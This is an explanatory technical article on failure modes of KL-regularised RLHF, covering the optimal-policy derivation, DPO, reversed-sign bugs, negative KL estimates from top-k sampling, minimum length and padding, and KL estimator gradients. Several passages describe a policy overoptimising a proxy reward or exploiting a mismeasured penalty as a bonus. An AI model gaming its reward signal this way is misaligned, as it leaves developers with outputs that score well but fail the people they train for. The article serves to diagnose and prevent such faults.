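# Failure modes of KL-regularised policy optimisation in RLHF

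## What does KL-regularised RLHF ask a language model to do?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the probability of a whole response to a prompt is the product of its tokens' probabilities. RLHF shifts these probabilities towards responses that people prefer. It usually trains the model to increase a learned score, the reward, with a penalty for differing from an earlier version of itself. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the procedure is called KL-regularised policy optimisation. The policy, written π, is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses.

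Researchers at OpenAI developed much of the method for applying KL-regularised RLHF to pretrained language models. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used it to train GPT-2 to continue stories in a cheerful or descriptive style and to summarise articles. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the KL penalty as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF as of 2026.

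### From comparisons to a reward

InstructGPT's training had three stages. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers, producing the supervised model. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. In the last stage, the policy started as a copy of the supervised model and generated responses to about 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored them without human review, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) made high-scoring responses more likely. The penalty measured how far the policy had moved from a frozen copy of the supervised model, called the reference model and written π_ref.

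Getting from rankings to scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring response y to response y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training the reward model minimises the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the comparisons, which makes the choices people made as probable as possible under the model.

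The predicted preferences depend only on differences between rewards for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards doesn't change them, and a score of 2 on one prompt can't be compared with a score of 1 on another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that such a shift also leaves the best policy under the penalty unchanged. Reward models also make mistakes. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers whose data they were trained on and 69.6% of choices by other labellers. Much of that shortfall reflects human disagreement, since the labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, but the score is still a proxy reward, an estimate of the quality that people care about.

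### Measuring distance from the reference model

For two distributions P and Q over the same responses, the KL divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)).

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes its value. Reverse KL, KL(π‖π_ref), averages over the policy's responses and grows when the policy often produces text that the reference model rarely would. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference model's responses and grows when the policy rarely produces text that the reference model often does.

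If a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them probabilities 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001, then a policy that always answers C has a reverse KL of log(1/0.001), about 6.9 nats. A policy that never answers C but keeps A and B in their old proportions has a reverse KL of only about 0.001 nats, but its forward KL is infinite because it gives zero probability to a response that the reference model can produce.

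RLHF usually penalises reverse KL. One practical advantage is that reverse KL can be estimated using only samples from the policy. The estimate is the average, over sampled responses, of the log-probability under the policy minus the log-probability under the reference model.

### The objective and its maximiser

For each prompt, training tries to maximise

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where E_π is the average over responses drawn from the policy. The full objective averages J over prompts. The penalty weight β is a price in units of reward per nat. Ziegler and colleagues set it to 0.1 for summarising news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. In their style experiments they adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at 6 or 10 nats, because runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different divergences. Six nats is a large distance: on a geometric average, each sampled continuation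 was about 400 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model.

The maximiser has an exact formula, and the derivation is short. Rafailov and colleagues and Lambert both give it. First write the divergence as an average over the policy's responses, so that the whole objective is one average:

J(π) = E_π[r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Then take out a factor of −β and move the reward inside the logarithm, using r/β = log exp(r/β):

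J(π) = −β E_π[log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)))].

This already looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not sum to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Substituting Z π_opt(y) for the denominator gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_opt).

Z depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on π, so training can improve the objective only by reducing the remaining divergence. This is the divergence from the optimal regularised policy, π_opt, rather than from π_ref. It reaches zero only at π = π_opt, so maximising reward minus the penalty is the same problem as imitating π_opt.

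Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π_opt(y)/π_opt(y′) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] × exp((r(y) − r(y′))/β).

A response that is k times rarer than another under the reference model needs a reward advantage of β log k to become equally likely. Two responses with equal rewards keep their old ratio at every β. And since reward and β enter only through their quotient, doubling both changes nothing, so a β of 0.1 in one experiment and 0.1 in another are comparable only if the reward scales are. (Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have variance 1 on the reference model's samples.)

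*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) spells out the formula's support condition, which is that a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward. Language models rarely assign a response exactly zero probability, but the probability of a long response can be extremely small.

### The three responses, worked through

Suppose response A has reward 0, and B and C each have reward 1. At β = 0.5, the factor exp(r/β) is 1 for A and e², about 7.39, for B and C. The unnormalised weights of A, B and C are then 0.90, 0.732 and 0.0074, which sum to Z = 1.639. At β = 0.1, the factor for B and C rises to e^10, about 22,000.

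| | Reference model | Reward | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.549 | 0.0004 |
| B | 0.099 | 1 | 0.446 | 0.990 |
| C | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0045 | 0.010 |
| Average reward | 0.10 | | 0.451 | 0.9996 |
| Reverse KL from reference (nats) | 0 | | 0.41 | 2.30 |

At β = 0.5, the optimal policy still gives the worthless answer A most often. Always answering B would earn the full reward of 1, but its divergence of 2.31 nats from the reference model would lower J to 1 − 0.5 × 2.31 = −0.16. That is worse than both the untrained reference model (J = 0.10) and the optimum (J = 0.25). B becomes more common than A once β falls below about 0.45, and at β = 0.1 always answering B is within 0.002 of the best possible J.

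C has the same reward as B, so B stays 99 times as likely as C in both columns. To become as likely as B, C would need an extra reward of β log 99, which is 2.3 at β = 0.5 and 0.46 at β = 0.1.

As β grows without limit, the optimum approaches the reference model. As β shrinks towards zero, the probability of A approaches zero and those of B and C approach 0.99 and 0.01, keeping the ratio they have in the reference model. When β is exactly zero, the objective no longer determines that ratio, because without a penalty every mixture of B and C earns the same reward.

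The exponential form comes from the reverse KL penalty. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the optimum under a forward KL penalty as β π_ref(y)/(λ − r(y)), where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example at β = 0.1, A then has a probability of 0.089, about 200 times its probability under reverse KL. The ratio of B to C is still 99 to 1.

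We can compute the optimum by hand for three responses, but we can't enumerate the sum Z over all possible texts, and training only approaches the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested how close it gets, using a small GPT-2 and a sentiment classifier as a fully known reward. They estimated the optimal policy's reward by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by exp(r/β). After two million training continuations, PPO fell well short of the best reward available at the same divergence, but longer training closed most of the gap.

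### A Bayesian reading, and a way to skip the reward model

The formula for π_opt has the same form as Bayes' rule, a starting distribution multiplied by a weight for the evidence and then normalised. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the optimal regularised policy as the posterior. Their derivation introduces a yes-or-no variable for whether a response is optimal and sets its probability to exp(r), which requires rewards of zero or less. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the example meets this requirement. At β = 0.5, the evidence weight is then 1 for B and C and e^(−2), or 0.135, for A. Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 0.122/(0.122 + 0.100) = 0.549, as in the table. Korbak and colleagues also show that the RLHF objective is a lower bound on the log-probability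 that a response is optimal. This is the bound used in variational inference, a standard technique for approximating an intractable posterior with a simpler distribution.

On this view, the KL penalty helps define the target distribution. Without it, maximising reward would put all probability on the highest-scoring responses. Korbak and colleagues point out that this loss of diversity would occur even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. They also distinguish between choosing a target distribution that doesn't express what people want and failing to reach the target in training.

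The Bayesian interpretation of KL-regularised RLHF has acknowledged limits. It does not explain why, in experiments at Anthropic, reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, and it gives little help in choosing β. The second gap is important because β determines how strongly the reward counts as evidence. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the likelihood comes from a model of how the data arose, but here an engineer sets that strength by picking β. The algebra is exact, but the "posterior" is only as credible as the reward model and the chosen β.

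Rafailov and colleagues put the same formula to practical use by solving it for the reward:

r(y) = β log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Z is out of reach, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only reward differences. In the difference Z cancels:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(β log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log(π_opt(y′)/π_ref(y′))).

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) substitutes the policy being trained for π_opt and adjusts it to maximise the probability of the recorded human choices. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. In the example at β = 0.5, the log-ratio is 1.506 for B and −0.494 for A. The difference is 2, and multiplying it by β recovers the reward gap of 1. DPO still assumes the Bradley–Terry model, and at every step it treats the policy as already optimal for the reward implied by the policy's own log-ratios.

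### Why developers accept the cost

Any positive β gives up some reward, 0.55 of a possible 1 in the example at β = 0.5. The main reason to accept this loss is that the reward model is unreliable away from its training data. Most of the comparisons behind InstructGPT were between outputs of supervised models, so the reward model's scores are untested on text from a policy that drifts far from them. Ouyang and colleagues state that they added the penalty to reduce overoptimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge": it limits the damage from a faulty proxy without repairing the proxy. The early summarisers support this view. One of them, trained with the penalty, copied whole sentences from news articles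 98% of the time, and labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 84% of articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the fault was in the labellers' judgements, which a distance penalty does little to correct.

Another reason for the KL term is to keep the text fluent. In their story-continuation experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to judge only style and relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic. A model can get a high sentiment score by stringing happy words together, but the reference model gives such strings very low probability, so the KL term penalises them.

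The evidence that the KL penalty preserves a model's existing skills is more mixed. InstructGPT got worse at reading comprehension, commonsense completion and French-to-English translation despite the penalty, and Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in updates on pretraining text. In the penalty's favour, Lambert reports an experiment by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which forgetting of earlier tasks closely tracked divergence from the initial model (R² = 0.96). But the experiment measured forward KL, so it supports staying close to the initial model in general and gives weaker support for penalising reverse KL, as RLHF does.

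*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* cites two 2025 projects that trained models to reason at large scale without a KL penalty. One of them used rule-based rewards, which leave less reward error to guard against than a learned model of human preferences does.

### The separate limit on each update

PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy, and this limit is easily mistaken for the KL penalty against π_ref. In each round, a snapshot of the current policy, π_old, generates a batch of responses, and PPO takes several optimisation steps on that batch. For every token, it tracks the ratio of the new probability to the snapshot's. Once the ratio has moved beyond a set margin, often 20%, in the direction that raises the objective, clipping removes any gain from moving it further. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) also describes a version that replaces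 clipping with a KL penalty, whose weight doubles or halves to keep each update near a target size. That weight is also called β, but it multiplies the divergence from π_old, not from π_ref.

The snapshot is updated along with the policy, so limiting the change in each round does not limit the total change. If each response in the example is a single token and B's probability grows by 20% a round, it rises from 0.099 to 0.88 in twelve rounds. *OR Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) notes that clipping puts no hard bound on the KL divergence or on cumulative drift. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability past the margin, but shared parameters and later steps can still move it past, even within one round.

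The restraints interact. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) argues that standard PPO confines each update to the overlap between a region around the reference model and a region around the current policy, with no good way to trade one off against the other. The paper tested a replacement on a helpfulness task, using two explicit KL penalties, one for each model. A language-model judge preferred the resulting responses to standard PPO's 59% of the time, or 60% when clipping was kept as well.

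## What happens when the sign of the reward or the penalty is wrong?

The RLHF objective adds a reward and subtracts a penalty, and one misplaced minus sign in the code can reverse either of them. Training then continues without crashing, but it optimises a different objective from the one the developers intended.

To see what each mistake does, add a fourth response to the running example: G, a string of gibberish with a reward of 0 and a probability of 10^−30 under the reference model. A still has a reward of 0, and B and C still have a reward of 1. At β = 0.5, the four combinations of signs have these optimal policies:

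| What training maximises | A | B | C | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reward − β KL (intended) | 0.549 | 0.446 | 0.0045 | 6 × 10^−31 |
| −reward − β KL | 0.985 | 0.015 | 0.00015 | 1 × 10^−30 |
| reward + β KL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −reward + β KL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### Reversing only the reward

If the reward is reversed and the penalty is intact, the optimal policy becomes π_ref(y) exp(−r(y)/β)/Z. The weights of B and C shrink by a factor of e^2, about 7.4, and A's probability rises from 0.90 to 0.985. G stays as improbable as before. The policy's divergence from the reference model is only 0.06 nats, compared with 0.41 nats for the intended optimum, so a developer monitoring the divergence would see nothing wrong.

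The mistake looks mild here because A was already the usual answer. It is much worse when the reference model occasionally produces something people strongly dislike. Suppose one response in a thousand is fluent but offensive and has a reward of −3. With the correct signs, its probability falls to about 1.5 in a million. With the reward reversed, it rises to 31%. If β is also lowered to 0.1, the policy produces almost nothing else.

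### Reversing the penalty

With a plus sign in front of the divergence, the exponential formula no longer applies. KL divergence is convex in π, meaning that a blend of two policies never has a higher divergence than the weighted average of their separate divergences. The average reward of a blend is exactly the weighted average of their rewards. Blending therefore never beats the better of the two policies, and the maximum is at a policy that always gives the same response. Such a policy has a divergence of −log π_ref(y), so its score is

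r(y) − β log π_ref(y).

This gives scores of 0.05 for A, 2.16 for B, 4.45 for C and 34.5 for G. If the reward is reversed as well, the scores are 0.05, 0.16, 2.45 and 34.5, so G, which is gibberish, again scores highest. The sign of the reward hardly matters here, because C would need a reward about 31 higher than G's to match its score.

In the four-response example, if β is below about 0.016, the correctly signed reward outweighs the reversed penalty and C scores highest. But real responses are longer, and each extra improbable token adds to the bonus from the reversed penalty. Ziegler and colleagues allowed summaries of up to 75 tokens. If the reference model gave every token in a 75-token summary a probability of one in a million, the summary would have a log-probability of about −1,036. With the β of 0.03 they used for Reddit posts, a reversed penalty would add 31 to its score, when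 rewards had a standard deviation of 1.

A policy would not sample a response with a probability of 10^−30 by chance, so training has to approach gibberish gradually. Early updates make some tokens slightly more likely than under the reference model. The reversed penalty rewards that increase, so later updates make the same tokens even more likely. Training may not end on the most improbable string, because every policy that always gives a single response is a local maximum of this objective.

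### The bug at OpenAI

Ziegler and colleagues made this kind of sign mistake while training GPT-2 to write cheerful continuations of stories. A change to their code flipped the sign of the reward, and the same bug flipped the sign of the KL penalty. Their reinforcement-learning code maximised a combined reward, r − β log(π/π_ref), that already contained the penalty. Flipping the combined reward reverses both terms, which gives the gibberish in the last row of the table and fits their remark that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text. A second flip of the penalty restores its proper sign and leaves −r − β log(π/π_ref). This matches the outcome they describe, a model optimised for negative sentiment that stayed close to natural language.

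The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative, even if the text was cheerful. With the reward reversed, the model therefore quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues called the result "maximally bad output". They were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

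OpenAI's researchers suggested letting any labeller halt a training run that had gone wrong, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the assembly line. This suits runs that collect labels during training, because the labellers are reading the policy's latest output while the engineers may not be. In such runs, OpenAI also recorded how often labellers preferred the policy's text to the original model's, a figure that should collapse when the reward is reversed. An automatic alarm triggered by that drop could have worked overnight too.

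In another experiment, Ziegler and colleagues trained with a correctly signed sentiment reward and no KL penalty. The samples included nonsense such as "These These These sound flowed instantly". The run with the reversed reward did have a penalty, and it produced readable but extremely offensive text. The penalty keeps text fluent by keeping the policy close to the reference model, but it doesn't make the content good, because the reference model can give a well-written offensive passage an ordinary probability.

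A KL penalty can permit a lot of bad content. A policy that produces only one kind of text, in the reference model's own proportions, has a divergence of log(1/p), where p is the reference model's total probability for that kind of text. The 10-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues used for sentiment would therefore let a policy write only in a style that the reference model produces once in 22,000 samples. The same target would let a policy produce G up to about 15% of the time, so the penalty doesn't fully guarantee fluency either.

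Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) give more recent evidence on fluency in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*. They trained a Norwegian model on its own responses, scored by a judge model that wrote poor Norwegian and did not grade fluency. Native speakers preferred this model's writing to that of a model trained on machine-translated answers in 67.5% of comparisons. Because the study compared learning from the model's own text with learning from translations, it supports the general idea of staying near what a model already writes well but doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty.

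### How a correctly signed penalty can become a bonus

The penalty can also turn into a reward even when every sign in the formula is right. This happens because training code measures the divergence by averaging the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) over generated text. According to *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023), many open-source implementations save memory by storing only the probabilities of the generated tokens instead of one for every token in the vocabulary.

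The log-ratio for a single response can be negative without anything being wrong. At the intended optimum for β = 0.5, it is −0.49 for A and 1.51 for B and C. More than half the samples are A, so more than half the measurements are negative. Their average over the policy's distribution is the true divergence, 0.41 nats, which can't be negative. A small batch can still average below zero by chance. With four samples, this happens only when all four are A, which is 9% of the time.

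An average that stays negative over many samples has a different cause: the text is coming from some distribution other than the policy's. Call the distribution that actually generates the text μ. Then the measured divergence averages

E_μ[log(π/π_ref)] = KL(μ‖π_ref) − KL(μ‖π).

When μ and π are the same, the last term is zero and the measurement is correct. The measurement is negative when the sampler μ is closer to the reference model than to the policy π. Because the code subtracts β times the measurement, the last term adds β KL(μ‖π) to the score. The policy therefore gets a higher score for diverging from its own sampler, and that divergence has no upper limit.

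### Top-k sampling, minimum length and padding

TRL is Hugging Face's library for training language models with reinforcement learning. According to Hugging Face's *Training FAQ*, top-k sampling or a minimum generation length can make TRL's measured KL negative. A forum post, *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, quotes another version of the FAQ that also lists padding as a cause.

Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. In the simplest case, k = 1 and each response in the example is a single token. Suppose the policy flattens its distribution to 0.40 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.25 for C. The sampler still picks A every time, because A is still the most probable. The measured divergence is log(0.40/0.90), or −0.81 nats, while the true divergence is 1.50 nats. At β = 0.5, the policy therefore receives a bonus of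 0.41 instead of a penalty of 0.75. The training samples are still all A, but later sampling from the full distribution will produce C a quarter of the time instead of once in a thousand.

A minimum length setting blocks the end-of-text token until the response is long enough. The *Training FAQ* describes a policy that responds by giving the end-of-text token a very low probability and other tokens very high ones, while the version of the FAQ quoted on the forum reverses these probabilities.

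A short calculation settles it. Let e be the policy's probability for the end token and e_ref the reference model's, and suppose the two models agree on the relative probabilities of all other tokens. The sampler can only pick one of the other tokens, and each of those has a log-ratio of

log((1 − e)/(1 − e_ref)).

This is negative when e is larger than e_ref, so the forum's version is right. If the reference model gives the end token a probability of 0.01 and the policy gives it 0.99, each forced token contributes −4.6 nats to the measurement, while the true divergence at that position is +4.5 nats. Over 20 forced tokens the measurement reaches −92 nats, which is a bonus of 4.6 at β = 0.05, the default in TRL's PPO trainer. The end token's higher probability doesn't change the text sampled during those 20 tokens, because the sampler discards that probability and rescales the rest. Lowering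 the end token's probability, as the *Training FAQ* describes, makes the measurement slightly positive, but adds only 0.01 nats per token even when the probability is zero.

When software generates several responses together, it fills the positions after the shorter ones with padding tokens until the longest is done. The policy didn't generate these tokens, so the code should leave them out of the KL calculation. If it includes them, the policy can reduce the measured divergence by making padding less likely, without changing its actual answers. If the reference model gives a padding token a probability of one in a million and the policy gives it one in a billion, each such token contributes −6.9 nats to the measured divergence. Thirty of them would add about 10 to the score at β = 0.05. Shorter responses get more padding, so the policy would also be rewarded for stopping early.

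### Does training exploit the bonus?

Hugging Face warns in its FAQ that exploiting such a fault can be much easier than learning the intended reward, but gives no measurements. The mechanism is also less direct than that warning implies, because PPO usually treats the sampled log-ratio as a fixed score. A bonus on a token therefore doesn't directly lower that token's probability. If anything, a high score makes the token more likely, which shrinks the bonus. But PPO also credits earlier tokens for the scores that follow, so it can favour openings that lead to tokens with negative log-ratios.

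A constant in the advantages can also start pushing the policy away from the sampler, even without a KL penalty. PPO weights each token by its advantage, a measure of how much better the outcome was than expected. In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) analyse what happens when the advantages contain a constant part c. This constant has no effect on average when the sampler μ and the policy π match, but when they differ, it moves the policy along −c∇KL(μ‖π). A positive c pulls the policy towards the sampler, while a negative c pushes it away and so increases KL(μ‖π), the same quantity that makes the measured penalty negative.

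Subtracting the average reward from each group of responses doesn't remove the constant. Long responses fail more often and contain more tokens, so the average advantage per token can be negative even when the average per response is zero. Wang and colleagues tested this on a 2-billion-parameter model learning to solve maths problems. They sampled with a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. When over-length answers counted as failures, the policy's distribution flattened rapidly and its accuracy on held-out problems fell to zero by step 50. Rescaling the policy's probabilities in the training code to match the sampler prevented the collapse, and accuracy was 69.2% at step 100. PPO's clipping didn't protect the policy. In shorter runs, four clipped updates per batch made the drift seven times as large. These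 runs are good evidence that a mismatched sampler can ruin a policy, but none had a KL penalty, so they don't show how often policies learn to make the KL negative to earn a bonus.

User reports are harder to interpret. *Unstable PPO training*, a forum post, describes a TRL run in which the measured KL reached −5,529.82, which at β = 0.05 would add 276 to the score. TRL displayed a warning that negative values might be "a precursor for failed training" and suggested checking the generation settings. The user had already tried several fixes, including setting a minimum length, which is a known cause of negative KL estimates. The average probability ratio between successive policies also exceeded 10^15, and the run then produced NaN (not-a-number) values. A numerical fault could explain all of this as well as a sampling mismatch could.

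### Which settings prevent it?

The *Training FAQ* recommends sampling from the policy's full distribution, with random sampling on, top-k off, top-p at 1.0 and the minimum length set to −1 so that the sampler never blocks the end token. It also suggests padding with the end-of-text token, since most models of this type have no padding token. Padded positions still need masking.

The principle holds for current libraries, though the exact list of settings comes from an older interface. The trainer described in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* is now in TRL's experimental module, and its PPO-specific options include a sampling temperature but not top-k, top-p or a minimum length. The temperature, which defaults to 0.7, divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A temperature other than 1 creates the same kind of mismatch unless the trainer also applies it when computing log-probabilities.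 Ziegler and colleagues avoided this problem in 2019 by building the temperature into the initial model, so that sampling and training used the same distribution.

TRL's PPO trainer can also subtract a fixed amount from the score of any response that lacks an end token. This is a safer way to influence length than blocking tokens, because it changes the reward and leaves the sampler unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues similarly gave a fixed reward of −1 to continuations without a full stop in the required range.

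Mismatched samplers are still in use elsewhere. Wang and colleagues surveyed training frameworks, technical reports and public recipes, and found that 7 of the 55 entries that disclosed their training sampler used a mismatched one without correction. Several frameworks added corrections only in 2026. In October, TRL's developers added rescaling to one of its trainers. In the same month, torchtitan's developers made the PyTorch training library reject top-p values below 1 until its trainer can reproduce truncated sampling. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation* gives a default KL coefficient of zero. Without a penalty, the measured KL cannot become a bonus, but the drift that Wang and colleagues describe can still occur.

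For developers who want to keep top-k sampling, the most reliable fix is to rescale the policy's probabilities over the tokens that the sampler kept. The code then compares μ itself with the reference model, and the average is KL(μ‖π_ref), which can't be negative. In the top-k example, the measurement changes from −0.81 to log(1/0.90), or +0.11 nats.

Importance sampling is a weaker remedy. It weights each sample by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the sampler. Lambert describes a version with capped weights as a crucial tool for stabilising modern training systems, where the generation and training software can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. But reweighting can't recover tokens that the sampler never picks. In the top-k example, the reweighted estimate is 0.40 × (−0.81), or −0.32 nats, which is still negative.

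Other implementations prevent negative values. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation* sets them to zero, following the earlier system AlpacaFarm. If the code does this for each response, it overstates the penalty even when sampling is correct. At the intended optimum for β = 0.5, the average rises from 0.41 to 0.68 nats. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) uses half the squared log-ratio, and Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* uses π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1. Neither can be negative, but in the top-k example they give 0.33 and 0.44 nats, far below the true 1.50.

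The *PPO Trainer* documentation calls the reward-model score minus the KL penalty the "ultimate objective" and says it should keep going up. A negative KL also pushes this total up, even while the score is falling, so developers need to plot the score separately.

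## Does the training code apply the penalty that the formula states?

The RLHF formula subtracts β times the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's distributions over whole responses. No code can compute this divergence exactly, because it is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 responses of 1,000 tokens. Code can compute the divergence exactly for the next token after a given prefix by summing over the vocabulary, but it still needs sampled responses to determine which prefixes the policy reaches. Training code therefore relies on averages over sampled responses.

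Training also needs the gradient of the divergence, the direction in which to change the model's parameters. A formula that estimates the value of the divergence well can still give the wrong gradient.

### Three estimators

John Schulman, one of PPO's authors, compared three estimators in a 2020 blog post. For a response y drawn from the policy, they are

k1 = log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

k2 = ½ [log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]²

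k3 = π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 + log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

k1 is the familiar log-ratio. It is unbiased, meaning that its average is the true reverse KL, but single values are noisy. k2 is usually less noisy when the two models are close, but its average is generally wrong. k3 adds π_ref/π − 1 to k1. The added term averages zero over the policy's samples, because Σ π × (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1, so k3 is unbiased too. It also tends to be large when k1 is small, which cancels much of the noise. At the running example's optimum for β = 0.5, the standard deviation is 1.00 for k1 and 0.29 for k3.

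k3 loses this advantage when the policy has nearly abandoned something that the reference model often produces. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy answers A about once in 2,450 samples, while the reference model answers A nine times in ten. Every sample of B or C gives a k3 of 1.40, well below the true 2.30 nats, and the rare A gives about 2,195. The standard deviation of k3 is then 44, compared with 0.2 for k1. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, demonstrate the same problem with a narrow bell curve as the policy and a wide one as the reference. In four runs of 10,000 samples each, k1 came within 0.01 of the true divergence of 1.13 every time, while k3 gave values between 0.66 and 0.98.

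### In the reward or in the loss

Training code can use a KL estimate in two ways. It can treat the estimate as a fixed number and subtract β times that number from the reward, as Ouyang and colleagues did with k1 for InstructGPT. Or it can add β times the estimate to the loss and differentiate the estimate's formula. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024, popularised k3 as a loss term. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and scores each relative to the group, so it doesn't need PPO's extra network for predicting rewards.

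These placements give different gradients. The policy affects the average of an estimate k both through the value of k for each response and through how often each response appears. The product rule gives one term for each effect:

∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k ∇log π].

Differentiating the KL estimate k as a loss gives only E_π[∇k], because automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed. Putting k in the reward instead gives only E_π[k ∇log π].

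The correct gradient follows from one identity. Probabilities sum to one, so E_π[∇log π] = Σ ∇π = 0, and therefore

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log(π/π_ref) ∇log π].

This is exactly what k1 gives in the reward. As losses, the three estimators give

k1: E_π[∇log π] = 0

k2: E_π[log(π/π_ref) ∇log π] = ∇KL(π‖π_ref)

k3: E_π[(1 − π_ref/π) ∇log π] = −Σ π_ref ∇log π = ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) derives all three results. When used as a loss, k1 contributes only noise because its gradient doesn't depend on π_ref. k2 gives the correct gradient, although it is the only one of the three that is a biased estimator of the KL value. k3 penalises the forward KL, an effect that Tang and Munos call incidental. All of k3's regularisation comes from the added term π_ref/π − 1, which was meant to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by a constant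 keeps the value estimate unbiased but changes the strength of the penalty by the same factor.

Putting k3 in the reward is worse. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that, at the token level, its expected gradient there is ∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π). Close to the reference model, the two gradients nearly cancel, leaving almost no penalty. Further away, the second term, the forward KL, acts as an unbounded bonus, so the policy can gain by abandoning any response that the reference model produces, good or bad. Using the same estimator in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, because it supplies both terms of the product rule.

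The names for the two directions of KL divergence vary between papers. Shah and colleagues use "reverse KL" for KL(π‖π_ref), while Tang and Munos use it for KL(π_ref‖π). They agree on the mathematics, so the order of the two models identifies the direction more reliably than the name does.

### A check on the three responses

A model turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. The table gives the gradient of each penalty with respect to B's logit at the intended optimum for β = 0.5. The true divergence there is 0.41 nats, and its gradient is 0.446 × (1.506 − 0.408) = 0.49.

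| Estimator | Average value | Standard deviation | Gradient as a loss | Gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.49 |
| k2 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| k3 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

The reward pushes B's logit up with a strength of 0.446 × (1 − 0.451) = 0.245. A correct penalty pushes it down with the same strength, 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.245, so training stops there. With k3 as a loss, the penalty pushes down with a strength of only 0.174, so B keeps rising until training settles at probabilities of 0.415 for A, 0.580 for B and 0.006 for C. The reverse KL is then 0.71 nats instead of 0.41. With k1 as a loss, the penalty's push averages zero and A disappears.

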